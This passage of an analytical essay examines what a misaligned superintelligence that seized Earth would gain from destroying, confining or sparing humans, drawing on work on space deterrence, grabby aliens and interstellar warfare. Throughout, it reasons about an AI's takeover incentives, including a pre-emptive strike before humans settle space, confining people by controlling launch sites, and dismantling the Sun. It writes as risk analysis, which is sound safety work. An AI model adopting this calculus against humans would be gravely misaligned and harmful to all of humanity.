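People who survived for any of these reasons would probably have lost control of their future permanently, but their lives wouldn't have to be miserable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that farm animals suffer because people get something from them. A mature superintelligence would get nothing useful from humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. With its technology, it could make even a small territory very comfortable.

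But the territory would stay small. A limited amount of matter can do only a limited amount of computing, so humans and their descendants could never become as capable as the AIs in charge. They would also have less to live on after the stars burned out than if they had kept their share of the other galaxies. Soares mentions several possible human futures, including a spare asteroid turned into a computer, an alien zoo or perhaps one star, and regards all of them as an enormous loss.

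The post's author therefore thinks humanity should be willing to wait up to 1,000 years before building a superintelligence. At Ord's rate, humanity would lose about one part in five million of the reachable resources by waiting that long, but it could lose almost all of them in a takeover, even if everyone were spared.

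## What if distant resources are defended?

The estimates so far assume that the AI could have the rest of the universe just by going there. If someone else held part of it, the AI would gain less by expanding, and Earth would be a larger share of what was left. In the extreme case, where the AI could never leave the Solar System, Earth would be about three millionths of the available mass and half of the nearby rock and metal.

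The other owners could be humans who had left Earth before the AI took over, or civilisations that began around other stars.

### Humans beyond Earth

Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of destroying any one human settlement, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If there are a hundred settlements, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses similar reasoning to ask whether aliens would attack humanity. To escape punishment, an attacker has to find the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy their ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else. The chance of punishment is therefore

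1 − (found × hit × destroyed × nobody else responds).

If the attacker is 95% sure of each of the four, the chance of punishment is 18.5%, and if it is 90% sure, the chance is 34%. An AI that only wanted Earth's material would need to be far surer. If punishment would lose it 1% of everything, and Earth were worth a billionth of everything, the attack would be worthwhile only if the AI's doubt about each of the four were no more than about one in 40 million.

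Settlers could do serious damage from far away. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would hit with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half that of all the world's nuclear weapons. An AI with most of its factories on one planet would have reason to fear this, though if that planet were Earth, a strike might also kill the people on it. One such probe would barely damage a Dyson swarm of billions of collectors.

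Distance would also give the settlers some warning. If the AI launched a weapon at 90% of light speed towards a colony around the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, the weapon would arrive almost six months after the light from its launch. At 99% of light speed, the colony would have about 16 days. The AI would also be aiming at the colony as it looked more than four years before the launch, so it could miss habitats built since then.

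Any survivors could rebuild. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing at 1% a year could reach seven billion in a little more than 700 years. It would take about 1,400 years at that rate, but even that is short for an AI that plans to cross billions of light years.

Distance helps much less if the AI doesn't have to send a weapon. If the settlements ran on copies of the AI that took over Earth, or on computers it could break into by radio, they could all fall together, and the calculation for a hundred independent attacks wouldn't apply. A settlement that depended on Earth for chips and spare parts could die without any attack. To be safer than people on Earth, settlers would need their own industry and AIs that the misaligned one couldn't take over. Nobody has built such a settlement. Korhonen thinks 100 to 200 years would probably be enough for a first permanent foothold in space.

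### A reason to strike before humans spread

Settlers with their own superintelligence would compete with the AI for the same stars. Suppose humans, if left alone, would eventually hold a tenth of the reachable galaxies. T, the value of removing humans as a threat, would then be at least a tenth. A war that prevented this would be worth fighting even with a 1% chance of losing everything, a risk that Earth's material would never justify.

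Once the settlers had left, destroying Earth would no longer stop them. Dispersal would therefore protect humans after it happened, but an AI that expected it would have a reason to attack before the settlers left.

Korhonen finds the same reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to start a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. If war was bound to come and would become more destructive every year, it seemed better to fight early. The idea faced moral objections and political difficulties, and once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons it could retaliate.

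He thinks the most dangerous civilisation would be one that could reach other stars with weapons but still lived in a single system, because one attack could destroy everything it had. An AI that had just taken over Earth would be in much the same position. It would also know far more about humans than distant aliens could.

But the AI could keep humans on Earth without killing everyone, by controlling launch sites and the factories that supply them. Fear of human expansion is therefore a stronger reason to confine people than to exterminate them, unless the AI is too weak to keep them confined.

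### Do arguments about aliens apply to Earth?

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilisations would build interstellar empires. A civilisation that spreads into empty space needs resources only for travel and construction. If the destination is inhabited, it also needs resources for a war, and Ćirković expects the amount needed to rise exponentially when the inhabitants actively resist. An arms race would use up resources that both sides wanted for other purposes. He adds that even the European colonial empires probably cost more than they brought in.

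He gives no calculation for the exponential rise, but it's reasonable to expect conquest to take much more effort than settling empty land. This gives an AI a reason to avoid occupied stars, but a weaker reason to avoid Earth, because the AI would already be here, wouldn't need to transport an invasion force, and would probably control some of the defenders' machines.

Ćirković expects most advanced civilisations to stay compact, like city-states, and to use their resources more efficiently instead of seeking more. He argues that the urge to spread comes from biological evolution and would fade in machines. But the instrumental argument for acquiring resources doesn't depend on biology, since an AI that wants more paperclips has a reason to expand. A city-state AI wouldn't necessarily be safe for humans. By his definition, an advanced civilisation uses all the energy of its home planetary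 system, which would leave none of the Sun's light for Earth.

Korhonen argues that any interstellar attack is a dangerous gamble and that a star-faring civilisation would gain very little by destroying a weaker one. It could already live in space, so one more planet would hardly matter. Destroying a species that could never threaten it wouldn't make it safer, and a failed attempt could leave survivors or witnesses who became enemies.

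Much of this doesn't apply to an AI that starts on the weaker species' planet. Early on, Earth's factories may be the only ones it has. Korhonen estimates that even with a million civilisations in the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date on arrival. An AI on Earth could watch people as it attacked them. Occupying a conquered planet for centuries to catch survivors would take aliens a lot of resources, but the AI might be staying on Earth anyway.

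The danger from witnesses applies better to an AI destroying Earth, because light from the destruction would keep travelling outwards and the AI couldn't stop it. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses to an interstellar attack would be relatives of the attacker or the victim, such as colonies. Humans have no distant colonies, so the AI would mainly have to worry about aliens it had never detected.

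*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines how such unseen parties affect the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should strike another as soon as it finds it. Liu Cixin's 2008 novel made the argument famous. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam reviewed assumed that everyone involved was known. In one of his examples, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it in every later round. Over three rounds, it can expect to survive 2.63 rounds if it strikes first and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is certain to be the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if it thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is 44.5% or less. With two hundred later rounds, that limit falls to 3.9%.

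Dam's result doesn't show that peace is the better choice, because an unseen party might also punish an agent for cooperating. The result concerns agents that want only to survive as long as possible, so it doesn't directly cover an AI that wants resources. Even a small chance of alien retaliation could outweigh the value of Earth's material to such an AI, but only if it thought aliens were more likely to punish it for killing humans than for sparing them.

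### When would expanding civilisations meet?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilisations, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they hold and last until another such civilisation displaces them. They want to explain why humans appeared so early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and evolution seems to need several very unlikely steps to produce advanced life, so most advanced life should appear long after humans did. They propose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising in the space they hold.

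Astronomers haven't seen any such regions. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because observers would usually see a slower expansion well before it reached them. They estimate that these civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that descendants of humans could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. They also estimate that each civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. For an AI from Earth, that would be between 0.0005% and 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates are within reach.

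These figures depend on this explanation of why humans appeared so early, and nobody has observed a grabby civilisation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also questions whether expansion is easy to see. Astronomers who searched for galaxies full of industrial waste heat found no obvious examples, but machines that emit less heat could have escaped notice. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes civilisations make were subtle, we could no longer use the empty-looking sky to infer how fast they expand.

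An AI would have to plan without knowing whether aliens were out there. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the reachable universe was empty, its expected share would still be at least half of the reachable resources. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, the possibility of aliens would then reduce the value of expansion by no more than half.

The AI might know more if it could see a rival. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a civilisation that is about to expand when it sees another just beginning to expand. The light is old, so the rival is already much closer than it looks. If both travel at 90% of light speed, the rival has covered 90% of the distance between them by the time the light from the start of its expansion arrives.

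Olson assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. His formula gives the following shares when the rival started three billion light years away.

| Speed of both expansions | Share the later civilisation keeps of what it could have had alone |
|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 55% |
| 60% of light speed | 27% |
| 90% of light speed | 6% |
| 99% of light speed | 0.6% |

At high speeds, the share is close to (1 − v)/2, where v is the speed as a fraction of light speed. Faster probes would help the later civilisation up to about 75% of light speed. Beyond that, the rival's head start would matter more than the extra reach. If there were two such rivals 90 degrees apart in the sky, and all three civilisations travelled faster than about 76% of light speed, the later civilisation would run into a rival in every direction.

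The rivals might also be misaligned AIs. Olson suggests that even if most alien species had no interest in expanding, their accidents with superintelligence could be among the largest things visible in the universe.

### Attack and defence across light years

Whether the first arrival could keep a galaxy depends on how hard it would be for others to capture. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* assumes that nobody takes over an occupied region, because every expanding civilisation has reached the same limits of technology. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight.

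The podcaster Rob Wiblin makes the case for defence in a 2026 episode of 80,000 Hours, based on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In the scenario, two civilisations 2.5 million light years apart are at war, and each controls a whole galaxy. One could fire lasers from huge numbers of stars at a single target with a combined power of 10^35 watts, enough to blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second (Wiblin says microseconds). The beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker's information about the target would be five million years old by the time it hit. The attacker could still predict where stars would be, but habitats that kept changing course at random could be almost anywhere.

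The attacker could instead send fast projectiles that steered towards their targets. If these travelled at 90% of light speed, defenders who saw the launch would have about a quarter of a million years to prepare. A small push from a laser would be enough to make a projectile miss, and would take far less energy than launching it.

To occupy the galaxy, the attacker would have to send ships that could stop. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge as saying that the extra fuel needed for braking would make this inefficient. Wiblin adds that the ships' exhaust would point at the defenders and be visible for thousands of years.

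The few ships that arrived would face an entire civilisation. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) models disputes over occupied planets with Lanchester's equations of combat, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Invaders outnumbered ten to one would therefore each have to be more than a hundred times as effective as a defender to win.

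The case for attack is strongest when the defender is young or unprepared. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, expect most aliens to be far older and stronger than humans, who would almost certainly lose a fight with them. Korhonen calculates that an infrared telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe travelling at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before it hit Earth. Even an advanced civilisation would be vulnerable if it kept its industry around stars. To protect itself, it would have to scatter into moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently.

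Defence therefore seems to have the advantage between mature, well-prepared galaxies. Wiblin notes that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by invading another. The advantage should be smaller between neighbouring stars, where the attacker's information is only a few years old. A defender's advantage over long distances doesn't protect people on Earth from an AI that is already here, because that AI could take Earth without crossing any distance.

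### The decision rule in a crowded universe

Rival civilisations would reduce the AI's total resources and so increase Earth's share of them, but Earth's material would still be a tiny fraction. Even the smallest territory in Hanson and colleagues' range, 100,000 galaxies with about 100 million stars each, has more than a billion billion times Earth's mass.

The effect on delay is larger. Suppose rivals surround the AI at equal distances, expand at the same speed, and would meet it after T years (a time here, not the threat in the decision rule). If the AI starts d years late, the meeting point moves towards home by half the distance it would have covered in that time. Ignoring the expansion of space, the AI loses about

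3d / 2T

of its final volume. For meetings 200 million to two billion years away, each year of delay would lose it between 0.75 and 7.5 billionths, or about four to forty times Ord's rate. The 27-day delay from setting aside 5% of a fast-growing economy for humans would then lose it at most about half a billionth. A slight preference for human survival could still outweigh that, though one worth only a trillionth couldn't.

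If defenders usually win, an AI also has more reason to stop a rival before it expands than to plan on defeating it later. Humans with a second superintelligence could claim galaxies that the first AI might never be able to take. But once the AI had settled and fortified its own galaxies, the defender's advantage would protect it from humans, so it would have less reason to kill those still on Earth.

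An AI's preparations for war could harm people even if it never fought one. Wiblin's cautious civilisation takes its stars apart and spreads their hydrogen among moving habitats. If an AI did this to the Sun, Earth would lose its light. The AI wouldn't need to hurry because of aliens hundreds of millions of years away, but human rivals who had just left the Solar System could give it only decades to prepare.
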